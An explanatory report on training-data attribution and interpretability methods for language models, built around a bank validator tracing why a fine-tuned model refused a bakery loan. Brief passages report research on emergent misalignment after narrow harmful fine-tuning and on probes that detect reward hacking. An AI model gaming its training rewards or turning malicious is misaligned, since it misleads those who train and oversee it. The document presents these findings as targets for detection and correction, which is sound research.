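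| Example removed | New mean | Predicted change in query loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | −0.75 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 4.67 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| 3 | 4.33 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| 10 | 2.00 | +1.50 | +4.00 |

Most of the predicted sizes are inaccurate, but their order is exactly right. A validator can decide which file to read first from the order alone, but needs accurate sizes to tell a credit committee how much the recommendation would change.

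The error in the curvature shrinks quickly as the data grow. In this simple model, the true shift is n/(n − 1) times the estimate, so with 40,000 examples the difference would be 0.0025%. Removing many examples at once makes the error larger. Removing 2,000 of the 40,000 would make the true shift about 5% larger than the formula predicts, before counting any effect of nonlinearity in the query loss.

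### What neural networks break

The derivation assumes the weights start at a true minimum, but developers rarely train neural networks until they reach one. If the slope is not zero at the start, cancelling the extra push no longer determines where the weights end up.

It also needs a positive-definite Hessian, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that a network's loss is often flat in some directions and curves downwards in others. Because the calculation divides by the curvature, it is undefined where the curvature is zero and reverses the sign of the effect where the curvature is negative. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive constant to the curvature in every direction. This makes the calculation possible, but the result no longer quite estimates the effect of retraining without the example.

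The third assumption is that a single training objective covers all the examples. A bank's model fine-tuned on loan files ends training near a minimum of the loss on those files, which may not be a minimum of the loss on the web text from pretraining. A validator could still use gradients to score both kinds of text and rank them together, but the derivation would not justify comparing the scores. Reinforcement learning fits the assumption even less well because the model generates the answers it learns from, so removing an early document could change every answer it later trains on.

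Randomness in training limits how precise the target of attribution can be. Two training runs on identical data can produce different models if they start from different random weights or process the data in a different order. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) therefore separate the error that a better method could remove from the variation that no method could predict from the data. Most methods estimate the average effect of retraining, but they fix the random choices and ask how one specific model would have turned out with different data. This is closer to a validator's question, since the bank will deploy one specific model.

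Removing one example at a time can also understate the combined influence of similar examples. Suppose thirty memos by the cautious officer all gave seasonal revenue as a reason for refusal. Each memo might have little counterfactual influence because the model would still learn the same pattern from the other twenty-nine, even if removing all thirty would reverse the recommendation.

The loss used for language models causes another difficulty. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, show that its gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. At p = 0.99 the factor is 0.01, so a document that taught the model something thoroughly can have almost no gradient left by the end of training. They avoid this by using the token's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), whose gradient lacks the factor.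 They also add up the scores of only the highest-scoring tokens in a document, because hundreds of irrelevant words can obscure the few that matter.

### Making the formula affordable

The Hessian has one row and one column for every weight. GPT-2 small is a 124-million-parameter model from 2019 that researchers still use for tests. A single layer of it can have 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, which makes about 2.4 million weights, and the Hessian for that layer would have 5.6 trillion entries. Nobody computes the Hessian in full, and attribution methods differ mainly in what they use in its place.

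**Gradient similarity** ignores curvature and scores a training example by multiplying its gradient with the query's gradient, entry by entry, and adding up the products. A high score means that learning from the example pushed the weights in a direction that also helps the query. Long documents tend to have large gradients and can rank first for every query as a result, so many versions first scale all gradients to the same size. Because the method counts every direction equally, a component that many gradients share for ordinary features of the text, such as the layout of a loan memo, can outweigh the component for seasonal revenue.

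**EK-FAC** (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps an approximation of the curvature. Within each layer, it combines two small tables, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and another for how the gradients at its outputs do. For the GPT-2 layer above, the tables have about 10 million entries in total instead of 5.6 trillion, and inverting them is enough to invert the combination. "Kronecker" refers to the way of combining the tables, and the eigenvalue correction uses another pass over the data to improve the estimated steepness in each direction. The method assumes that a layer's inputs and output gradients vary independently, and it usually ignores interactions between layers. It uses full-size gradients, which are too large to store for every training example, so the software normally has to recompute them for each new batch of queries.

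**Projected-gradient methods** avoid the repetition by storing a compressed gradient for each example. Multiplying a gradient by a table of random numbers reduces millions of entries to a few thousand while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. TRAK introduced this approach for attribution at scale and estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. The table can be too large to be practical. Reducing the gradient of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs to 65,536 entries would take a table of about a trillion numbers. LoGRA compresses the input side and the output side separately, from 4,096 to 256 each, which takes about two million numbers in total.

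TrackStar, the method that found the Gerlaw City passage, adds several corrections. It divides each entry of a gradient by the typical size the training software recorded for that entry, scales all gradients to the same length, and gives less weight to directions that many queries share, such as those that come from the question's template. When Chang and colleagues didn't scale the gradients to the same length, they often retrieved long, irrelevant passages. But this scaling also removes information about size, so a TrackStar score is useful for ranking examples but doesn't predict how much the loss would change.

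### Following the training run

Unlike the methods above, which use the finished model, another family of methods goes back over the training run and tracks how each example's effect grew or faded. An early version, TracIn, compares gradients at several saved checkpoints and adds up the results. More complete versions also calculate how later steps changed the effect. Under plain gradient descent, each later step multiplies the effect by 1 minus the product of the learning rate (step size) and the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, about 35% of the original effect would remain after ten more steps. Where the curvature is zero, the effect would persist to the end of training.

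This approach doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, but it does need a record of the run. SOURCE reduces the work by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the curvature as constant within each. The formula must also match how the developer trained the model. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that existing methods assumed plain gradient descent, whereas developers now almost always use AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight and carries momentum from one step to the next. Correcting the formula substantially improved agreement with retraining in all four of their settings. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps still to come, which suggests that attribution is most accurate for short fine-tuning runs with a low learning rate.

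MAGIC calculates the influence function exactly. Ilyas and Engstrom treat the training run as a single function that takes the weight on each example as input and gives the loss on the query as output. They work backwards from the last training step to the first, reloading or recomputing the model's state at each step and adding up each example's contribution. The method still treats effects as proportional to the weight on an example, so it becomes less accurate as more data is removed.

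MAGIC's running time depends on the number of queries, because each one needs its own pass backwards through training. A pass takes three to five times as long as training the model. For one query on a small image classifier, Ilyas and Engstrom needed 15 minutes on a single processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. With many queries, TRAK and EK-FAC are faster because they can reuse most of their computation. If fine-tuning the loan-memo model takes ten hours, explaining one draft with MAGIC would take 30 to 50 hours, and explaining a hundred drafts 3,000 to 5,000 hours.

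MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which slightly changing the weight on a training example doesn't cause an erratic jump in the result. Many standard training recipes don't meet this condition. Developers can often adjust the recipe to meet it. They can also treat the model after its first few hundred steps as the starting point, but the analysis then misses whatever the model learned in those steps.

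### Learning from random subsets

Datamodels measure the effects of real retraining instead of relying on gradients. A researcher trains many models, each on a random subset of the data, and records how each one responds to the query. A regression then estimates how much the presence of each example raised or lowered the response, usually assuming that the effects of individual examples add up.

Training even one large model is expensive, so recent work tries to imitate retraining. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) leaves the original model unchanged and learns a small adjustment to its internal activations for each subset of the training data, designed to mimic what more training on that subset would do. The method assumes that only a few examples matter for any one query, which makes it possible to estimate millions of individual effects from hundreds of subsets. For a model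 with 1.38 billion parameters, this took 9.9 hours on one processor, compared with an estimated 52 hours for LoGRA. Because the adjustments only simulate retraining, someone would still have to check them against models that were actually retrained.

Actual retraining may be more practical for a bank than these figures suggest. If 50 officers wrote the 40,000 loan files, the validator could include or leave out each officer's files as a block. The validator would then have 50 effects to estimate instead of 40,000, and 200 fine-tuning runs would be plenty for an ordinary regression. At ten hours each, the runs would take 2,000 hours of computing, about as much as explaining 50 drafts with MAGIC, and the same models could then be used for any number of drafts. The results would show which officers' files mattered, including groups of memos with the same lesson, but not which individual memo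 to read.

### The linear datamodelling score

Researchers usually test an attribution method by checking how well it predicts the results of retraining on random subsets of the training data. They train a model on each subset and record its loss on the query. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores for the examples in that subset. The linear datamodelling score is the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the recorded losses, averaged over many queries. This correlation compares only how the predictions and losses rank the subsets. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

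The four-number model can show what the score detects. Two of the four examples can be removed in six ways. For each pair, the table adds the predictions for the two single removals and compares the total with the actual change in loss on the query value of 5. Adding the scores of the removed examples gives the same test as adding those of the retained ones, apart from the sign.

| Examples removed | Predicted change in query loss | Actual change |
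|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1.25 | +0.63 |
| 1 and 3 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.75 | −0.38 |
| 1 and 10 | +0.75 | +2.63 |
| 2 and 10 | +1.00 | +4.00 |
| 3 and 10 | +1.25 | +5.63 |

The score is 0.77, although the same method ranked the single removals perfectly. Removing either 1 or 2 brings the mean closer to 5, but removing both moves it past 5 to 6.5, so the removal predicted to help most makes the loss worse.

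The score also depends on how much data the researcher removes, so results from different experiments are hard to compare. MAGIC scored 0.97 on a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters when Ilyas and Engstrom dropped a random 1% of the data, and lower when they dropped 20%. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, dropped half the data, which is a much harder test for any method that extrapolates from small changes. They trained GPT-2 small five times on each of 100 subsets to average out the randomness, for a total of 500 runs.

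Nobody can retrain a very large model to test an attribution method, so researchers often use the tail-patch score instead. They take the examples that a method ranks highest, train the finished model on them for one more step, and measure how much the probability of the output rises. A rise shows that the examples can push the finished model towards the output, but not that the model would have behaved differently if it had never trained on them.

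### What it costs

LoRIF is a version of the projected-gradient approach that needs less storage. The compressed gradient for one layer is a table, which might have 256 rows and 688 columns in a model with 7 billion parameters. LoRIF approximates this table as the product of one column and one row, so it stores 944 numbers instead of 176,128. It also keeps only the most important directions of the curvature. The column-and-row approximation captures only 31% to 39% of the squared size of the gradients in the 7-billion-parameter model. But the space it saves allows a much less severe random compression beforehand, and Li and colleagues found that this was usually the better use of a given amount of storage.

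They measured the costs on three models, with queries in batches of 487 for GPT-2 small and 1,000 for the other two. The preparation and query times are for one Nvidia H200, a high-end AI processor, except that preparing the data for the largest model used two.

| Model and training examples | Method | Preparation | Storage | Time per batch of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), 233,000 examples | EK-FAC | 7 hours | 2 GiB | 20 hours |
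| | LoGRA | 37 minutes | 575 GiB | 3.5 minutes |
| | LoRIF | 6 hours | 511 GiB | 4.8 minutes |
| OLMo-3-7B, 2.2 million examples | LoGRA | 68 hours | 1,639 GiB | 13 minutes |
| | LoRIF | 72 hours | 647 GiB | 7.8 minutes |
| Apertus-70B, 3.8 million examples | LoGRA | 180 hours | 1,815 GiB | 18 minutes |
| | LoRIF | 200 hours | 1,335 GiB | 14 minutes |

On GPT-2 small, EK-FAC had the best linear datamodelling score at 0.39, followed by LoRIF at 0.34 and LoGRA at 0.31. EK-FAC keeps no gradients, so it needs hardly any storage but takes 20 hours of computing for each batch. A bank that investigates a few disputed drafts a year might accept that, but one that wants to trace every refusal would need stored gradients. With one of its much smaller settings, LoRIF used 17 GiB and answered the GPT-2 queries in under half a minute, but its score fell to 0.21.

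All the examples for the two larger models came from fine-tuning. Li and colleagues cut the examples for Apertus-70B to 512 tokens each, so the 3.8 million examples contained at most 1.9 billion tokens. If the bank's 40,000 loan files average 10,000 tokens, they contain 400 million tokens in total. If computing time and storage grow in proportion to the number of tokens, preparing the files for a model of that size would take at least 80 processor-hours and just under 300 GiB of storage. Computing time and storage are therefore no great obstacle to attribution over the bank's own files, provided that the bank has the model's weights.

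OLMo-2-32B-Instruct was pretrained on 4.6 trillion tokens, about 2,400 times as many as Li and colleagues processed for Apertus-70B. Scaling up their figures for a 70-billion-parameter model gives roughly 950,000 processor-hours, or 40 days on a thousand processors, and more than three petabytes of storage. The computation is in the same range as pretraining the model, as expected, since training also computes a gradient for every piece of text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues called influence functions intractable for training data of this size. These estimates suggest that they are very expensive but possible for a large AI developer, and effectively out of reach for a bank.

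The largest complete search with stored gradients among these studies is still the one over C4, which has only 160 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues stored 65,536 numbers for each of C4's 365 million passages, which took 87 terabytes. At the same rate per token, the OLMo-2 data would need about 2,500 terabytes. OLMoTrace searches the OLMo-2 data with 40 terabytes of disk and no AI processors, but it finds only matching words.

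## How accurate attribution is on language models

A bank has the resources to run attribution over its own loan files, but the top-ranked files may not be the ones that influenced the model. In controlled tests, the share of correct examples in the top ten ranged from about 25% to almost 90%, depending mainly on what the model had learned. When researchers deleted the top-ranked examples and retrained the model, its behaviour sometimes changed a great deal and sometimes changed no more than when they deleted random examples.

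### Finding text that is known to matter

To grade a ranking, a researcher must already know which training text taught the model a particular behavior. Sindlinger and colleagues identified this text by training pairs of models. They trained one model on a full collection of text and the other on the same collection without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as a particular grammatical pattern. If only the first model handled the pattern correctly, it had probably learned it from the removed sentences. The researchers then ran influence functions on the first model and counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property.

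The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. Each search covered a sample of about 5 million sentences, so guessing would rarely have worked. For sentences like "There are few cars" (rather than "There are all cars"), the best method reached 86%. The best results for question word order and for words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative, were at most 51%. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best result was 30%, although a simple keyword search found the right sentences every time. Facts were also hard to trace, with results of at most 35% for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia.

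K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, did best on grammar, and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity, which needs the least compute of the three, was consistently the weakest.

These figures also come from a favourable set-up. Sindlinger and colleagues scored each training sentence by how much more it supported a correct test sentence than a nearly identical incorrect one, which cancels out what the two share. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for three of the five kinds of query but was not enough for reflexives or words like "anymore". A validator could create such a contrast for the bakery by comparing "refuse" with "approve", but the right opposite of "seasonal revenue makes repayment uncertain" is harder to choose.

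Some of the apparent mistakes may have been reasonable. The test would count attributing a prediction to a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" as an error because the sentence contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could still teach a model to match "boy" with "his" and "himself".

### Why a fact may have no source sentence

The facts were relations between two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. Sindlinger and colleagues tested the Wikipedia model on 3,221 facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in its training text, and it got 20.5% right. For each fact the model had learned, they removed every sentence in which they detected both names, and any sentence that mentioned only one name if that name was fairly rare. A new model trained on the remaining text was only 3.2 points less accurate. In the same experiment on the other text collection, accuracy fell by 3.7 points.

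The small drop is the net result of larger changes in both directions. The original model got about 660 facts right (20.5% of 3,221), and the new model got 261 of those wrong. If the researchers used the same test for a learned fact throughout, the new model still got about 400 right without the sentences that stated them in its training text, and it gained about 160 that the original model had got wrong. The researchers attribute such gains to the multiple-choice format. For example, with "Warsaw" removed from the training text, the model no longer chose it over "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

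The new model may have kept some of the 400 facts because the filter left in most mentions of common names such as "France", and a model that has often seen a name may give it just because it is a likely answer. It may also have inferred some answers from related facts. The filter probably missed some sentences that stated the facts too, such as those that called a city by an unusual name. Unless these misses explain most of the 400, many of the answers didn't depend on any particular sentence that stated the fact, though an attribution method would still return ten top-ranked training examples for each.

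Sindlinger and colleagues measured precision only on facts that the second model had lost, and so depended on the removed text. Even then, 66% of the sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top ten for the Wikipedia model named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. About 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame the fragments on scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

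The sentences with one name may still be correct attributions, because they are far more common than sentences with both, and thousands of mentions of Paris could well make the model more likely to answer "Paris" to any question about a capital. Influence and support differ here, as they did for Gerlaw City. If the remark about the bakery rests on thousands of passing references to seasonal trade, the bank can't correct it by removing one document, and the top ten would be a tiny sample of what the model learned from.

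### Repetition, look-alikes and rephrased questions

Invented facts make it easier to see why a method fails, because the model can't have learned them anywhere else. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on made-up functions that always return the same value and on made-up rules for sorting objects into queues. They changed one property of the training data at a time and measured what share of the N documents that taught a fact appeared in the method's top N.

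Repetition made TRAK and EK-FAC much less accurate. When the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, the share that TRAK found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Most other gradient-based methods did poorly regardless of the number of documents. When Yu and colleagues then added distractors, documents that copied the format of the test question but described an irrelevant function, TRAK's score dropped to almost zero. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method scored above 0.32. Keyword search did well on both tasks because the functions and rules had distinctive vocabulary.

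A bank's lending habits probably recur across many files, and its loan memos all follow a similar format. The cautious officer's thirty memos about seasonal revenue would therefore pose both difficulties, and they would lack the invented names that made keyword search so effective.

Yu and colleagues removed much of the problem with two corrections. They used a log-odds loss and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with distractors and 50 documents per function, these corrections raised the score of plain gradient similarity from 0.01 to 1.00. Averaged over all the data sets, six methods improved by 35 to 72 percentage points.

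The tests used one-token answers, but a loan memo has hundreds of tokens. The best number of tokens to keep also differed between the two tasks. Yu and colleagues could tune that number because they knew the right documents, but a bank investigating a real draft would not know them.

Provenance is a separate question, and *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) gives some idea of how well methods establish it. The study uses FakeWiki, a larger collection of 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented people, places and things. The researchers continued pretraining nine models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on these articles and reworded versions of them. The collection also includes decoys that keep an article's subject and style but omit or alter the facts needed to answer the test questions. A method succeeds if its top ten results include any document that supports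 the model's answer.

| How the researchers asked the question | Best existing search method | New ranker trained on labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Inside a role-play scenario | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by unrelated text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| With many words replaced by a code | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Indirectly, or in several steps | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

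The researchers trained the new ranker on answers whose source articles they already knew, and tested it on other articles. A bank would have to create such labelled examples itself. The low score for indirect questions matters more, because a draft loan recommendation seldom answers a direct question about one document.

### One example's effect and the random seed

Predicting what would happen without a document is harder than finding a relevant one. Deng and colleagues tested such predictions by leaving one example out of a single training step and repeating the rest of the run with the same data in the same order. They compared the actual change in loss with the change predicted by their corrected formula for AdamW. For GPT-2, further trained on Wikipedia text, the rank correlation was between 0.73 and 0.84, depending on the learning rate. For Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned on instructions,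 it was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate and 0.28 at the highest. With the uncorrected formula, the correlation for Llama never exceeded 0.33.

The lowest learning rate for Llama was 0.0000005, well below what developers normally use to fine-tune all of a model's weights, so the weaker figures are probably closer to practice. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. In their tests, the estimated and actual errors had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89. A validator might use these estimates to decide which scores to disregard.

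They held the random choices in training fixed, but a bank that retrains its model next year will probably not reproduce the old run exactly. Suppose the bank fine-tunes on the same 40,000 files many times, changing only the random seed, and the model's probability of recommending refusal for the bakery varies with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Suppose also that removing one memo lowers the average probability by 0.05 points. With n runs on each version of the data, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

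5 × √(2/n)

It would take 80,000 runs of each version for the effect to be twice the standard error. With one run of each, removing the memo might seem to raise or lower the probability by several points, and another pair of seeds could give the opposite result. The memo's effect has an exact value within one fully specified run, but that value may not be stable across runs.

The effect of a group of files is much easier to measure. If removing all 800 files by one officer lowered the average by 10 points, two runs with the files and two without would meet the same standard, provided the bank already knew how much results vary between runs.

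Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose to include this variation in what attribution measures. They treat the result of training as a distribution over possible models and ask how removing an example would change the distribution's average, its spread between runs, or its whole shape. On a small regression problem, the example with the largest effect on the average prediction was different from the one with the largest effect on the distribution. Removing the second example barely moved the average but made the predictions much less certain. In an experiment on recognising handwritten digits, they used influence functions to choose examples whose removal should make the results vary less between runs. When they retrained without those examples, the results did vary less.

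They also offer a justification for influence functions that doesn't require training to reach a single minimum. If the learning rate shrinks suitably and training runs long enough, then under some further conditions an example's effect through the whole training run converges to the influence function, except in directions where the loss is flat. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two reached about 90% late in training. Language-model developers usually stop well short of convergence, and none of these experiments used a language model.

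Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that an attribution method may do badly in tests that remove one training example only because those tests are so noisy. This is a fair defence, but the same noise makes it hard to show that the method is accurate.

A distribution helps less to explain the bakery draft, which came from one model, but it describes what the bank's training procedure tends to produce. That matters more if the bank retrains often. If the recommendation for the bakery switches between approval and refusal depending on the seed, the bank should want to know that anyway, and it could find out with a few fine-tuning runs and no attribution.

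### Changing the top-ranked examples

For a bank, the most practical test is whether acting on the ranking changes the model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried this on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They mainly studied whether a model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to pick the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that it estimated would encourage this behaviour most, and the 2.5% that it estimated would discourage it most. For each set, they tried deleting it, doubling its weight in training, and rewriting the responses while keeping the questions, and they fine-tuned again each time.

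Deleting the examples or doubling their weight, the changes that influence functions are supposed to predict, had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses worked much better, and usually worked better on the chosen examples than on random ones. The researchers found a similar pattern for refusal of harmful requests with the 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the model's scores on one set of such requests, where a higher score is safer and the unmodified model scored 0.792.

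| Change to the training examples | Examples ranked as encouraging refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double their weight | 0.779 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite the responses to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite the responses to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.346 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly taught refusal did less harm than deleting random ones. The small differences in the first two rows may be noise, but an accurate ranking should have produced clearer ones. In the last row, random examples did almost as much damage as the chosen ones, although the gap was much wider on some other benchmarks. The rewriting that improved safety also made the model do worse on a test for needless refusals, where its score fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

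So EK-FAC could find training examples that were useful for changing the model's behaviour without correctly predicting the effect of removing them. This matters to the bank because evidence that some files are relevant to how the model treats seasonal firms is weaker than evidence that those files are why it refused the bakery.

Deletion has worked elsewhere. Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents from a benchmark for tracing facts and retrained the model. When they removed the most documents, EK-FAC's standard scores led to a 30% drop in factual accuracy. Using the log-odds loss and only the top ten tokens increased the drop to 46%. For TRAK, the log-odds loss alone increased the drop from 8% to 40%. Keeping only the top tokens mattered much less here than for the invented functions.

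Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, also changed models' behaviour by filtering training data. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as incorrect medical advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Each data set was half harmful and half benign examples. Removing the highest-ranked examples made the retrained models substantially less malicious, while training on only the top 10% to 20% could make them more malicious than training on the full set.

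Kowal and colleagues also trace the strength of a concept inside the model, represented by a direction in its activations, such as one associated with malice. An ordinary influence function traces a single output, so it may pick up on incidental words in it. Tracing the concept identified the harmful data better than standard influence functions did in all their tests of this kind. The bank could similarly trace the model's general tendency to treat seasonal firms as risky, if someone could find a direction that represented it.

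A much faster version measures only how strongly each training example activates the concept. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for influence functions. It sometimes failed completely when the training examples were far removed from the behaviour, as when training on incorrect school mathematics made a model malicious. But it did well on a real collection of assistant conversations. Training on the 5% of the data that it rated safest gave the same capability score as training on all of it, and lowered the score for malicious behaviour from about 2.3 to 0.8 on a 100-point scale.

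Deletion may have failed for Luo and colleagues and worked for the others because the behaviour was spread differently through the training data. If half the data is harmful, an attribution method has a strong pattern to find, and the researcher can remove much of that data. But when many ordinary examples each teach a behaviour a little, deleting 2.5% leaves many of them behind. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, and they also differ in their models and measures. But it fits the evidence on repetition, and it is another reason to remove an officer's files as a block before retraining.

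Kowal and colleagues ran a similar test, grouping training examples by concept and removing the most influential groups. Their method again changed behaviour more than standard influence functions did.

### Whether different methods agree

If several methods ranked the same files first, a validator could have more confidence in the result. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) from a separate model, or overlapping words. They fine-tuned each of seven base models separately on five data sets, producing 35 models, and compared the methods on 1,000 random documents per model.

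They measured agreement in three ways. The first checks whether two documents that are similar under one method are also similar under the other. The second is the rank correlation between the two complete lists. For the third, they took random pairs of documents and tested how often the scores from one method predicted which document the other would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time.

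On this third measure, only pairs of methods of the same type exceeded 75%. Among pairs of different types, only word overlap and embeddings exceeded 65%. Rank correlations across types were weak, and the correlation between gradient methods and embeddings was negligible. The pattern was similar across models and data sets, so a validator probably can't avoid it by choosing a different base model.

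The three measures also gave different results. Schoenegger and Roth used each measure to sort the methods into families, and the results from different kinds of measure had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.30. For example, influence functions and plain gradient similarity had almost no rank correlation, but each predicted the other's choices between pairs of documents well. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree about pairs without agreeing about the whole list, and that one may still be a useful substitute for another.

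A less reassuring explanation is that the two methods produced similar rankings for some queries and nearly opposite rankings for others. The researchers fitted the prediction separately for each query and allowed it to run in either direction, so it would succeed equally well if one list were the reverse of the other. With 75% accuracy, roughly three-quarters of the pairs are either in the same order or in the opposite order. An average rank correlation near zero would then suggest that the order mostly matched for some queries and was mostly reversed for others. A validator could find that a memo encouraged the refusal according to one method and discouraged it according to the other.

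Kowal and colleagues found only moderate agreement even between two methods that use the same curvature approximation. On three of their four data sets, the correlation between standard influence functions and their concept-based version ranged from 0.37 to 0.45. These comparisons don't show which method is right, but an independent reviewer who uses a different type of method should expect a different list of influential training examples.

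### Accuracy by scale and training stage

| Training stage | Largest model | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining from scratch | GPT-2 medium, 5.6 billion tokens | Correct sentences in the top ten, best method | 30% to 86% for grammar; up to 35% for facts |
| Continued pretraining | GPT-2 | Rank correlation with the effect of leaving out one example | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Continued pretraining | 8 billion parameters | A supporting article in the top ten, trained ranker | 18% to 77%, depending on the question |
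| Fine-tuning | 1 billion parameters | Rank correlation with the effect of leaving out one example | 0.28 to 0.67 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary data | 7 billion parameters | Whether deletion changes behaviour more than random deletion | Not reliably |
| Fine-tuning on half-harmful data | 8 billion parameters | Whether removing top-ranked data reduces bad behaviour | Yes |

MAGIC's near-perfect score in fine-tuning shows that much higher accuracy is possible when a developer can follow the whole training run and asks about removing very little data. For pretraining, the controlled evidence covers only models far smaller than any a bank would buy. The 5.6 billion tokens are about a thousandth of the text used to train OLMo-2. Larger models may learn more from abstract patterns and less from particular sentences, which could make the influential text more relevant in meaning to the output but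 harder to recognise as its source.

None of these experiments traced behaviour to reinforcement learning. The models that learned the FakeWiki articles had already been through instruction tuning, which often includes some reinforcement learning, but the researchers looked only for the articles they added later. A bank therefore can't use the accuracy figures to judge how well attribution would work if a reward for firm conclusions had led the model to refuse the bakery. A developer who suspected the reward could test this more directly by changing it and repeating that stage of training.

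The bank's own fine-tuning is the stage of its model's training most like these experiments, but their results vary too much for the bank to rely on any of their accuracy figures. Its validator could instead measure accuracy by adding thirty invented memos to the fine-tuning data, each recording a loan refusal to a firm from a fictitious town. After fine-tuning a test copy of the model on this data, the validator would count how many of the thirty the attribution method ranks at the top when the model refuses such a firm. Repeating the test with a single memo, and with decoys that mention the town but record an approval, would show whether the method can handle the kinds of files the bank has.

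## What mechanistic tools show about a model's workings

Mechanistic tools can show that a language model represents a concept, and that changing the representation changes what the model writes. They seldom fully explain how the model reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the steps behind individual outputs of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A validator who can't find the loan files behind the bakery's refusal can still use these tools to test what the refusal depends on.

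All the tools read or change the model's activation, a long list of numbers it keeps for each token. Every layer adds to this list. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and layers called MLPs process the information at each token separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a fixed table to get a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A validator can save the activation at any layer while the model processes the bakery's application, or alter it before the next layer runs.

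### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the model's activations. To build one for seasonal trade, a validator would run the model on a few hundred loan files, save the activations at one layer, label each file as seasonal or not, and find the weights w and constant b that make

score = w · activation + b

high for the seasonal files and low for the others. The validator would then check the probe's accuracy on new files.

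High accuracy is evidence that the property can be predicted from what is in that layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information. A model that has just read "closed from January to March" will almost certainly carry some trace of it, whether or not this affects the recommendation. The probe may also have picked up something else that correlates with the property. Suppose the bank refused 80% of seasonal applicants and 30% of the rest. A probe that only detected signs of a likely refusal would still correctly classify 75% of a sample with equal numbers of seasonal and other applicants.

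Probes need very little computing, so a developer can run them on every output. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for cases where a model earns a high score in training without doing the intended task. The company found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and used it to detect the behaviour in real time. Correlation may be enough for such an alarm if it holds when the model or its inputs change, but a credit committee that wants to know why the model refused the bakery needs more than correlation.

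### Sparse autoencoders

A validator using a probe has to choose the concept beforehand, whereas sparse autoencoders search for concepts without a predefined list. Looking for concepts in single neurons works poorly because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

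A sparse autoencoder is a separate, much smaller network that rewrites an activation x as a combination of features. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a study of language models in finance by two analysts at Barclays, give the standard form:

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x′ = W_dec h

Here h lists how active each feature is, with negative values set to zero, and x′ is the reconstructed activation. Each column of W_dec is the direction in the activations that belongs to one feature. Training makes the following as small as possible:

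‖x − x′‖² + α‖h‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the total activity of the features, so that only a few are active at once.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and for the bakery they are (1, 1). One autoencoder has a feature for seasonal trade, (1, 0), and another for thin cash reserves, (0, 1). It reconstructs the activation as the sum of the two, with a total activity of 2. A second autoencoder has both of these features and a third for fragile food businesses, (0.71, 0.71). It reconstructs the activation as 1.41 times the third feature, which incurs a smaller penalty because the total activity is lower. Both reconstructions are correct, but a validator would report two concepts from the first autoencoder and one from the second.

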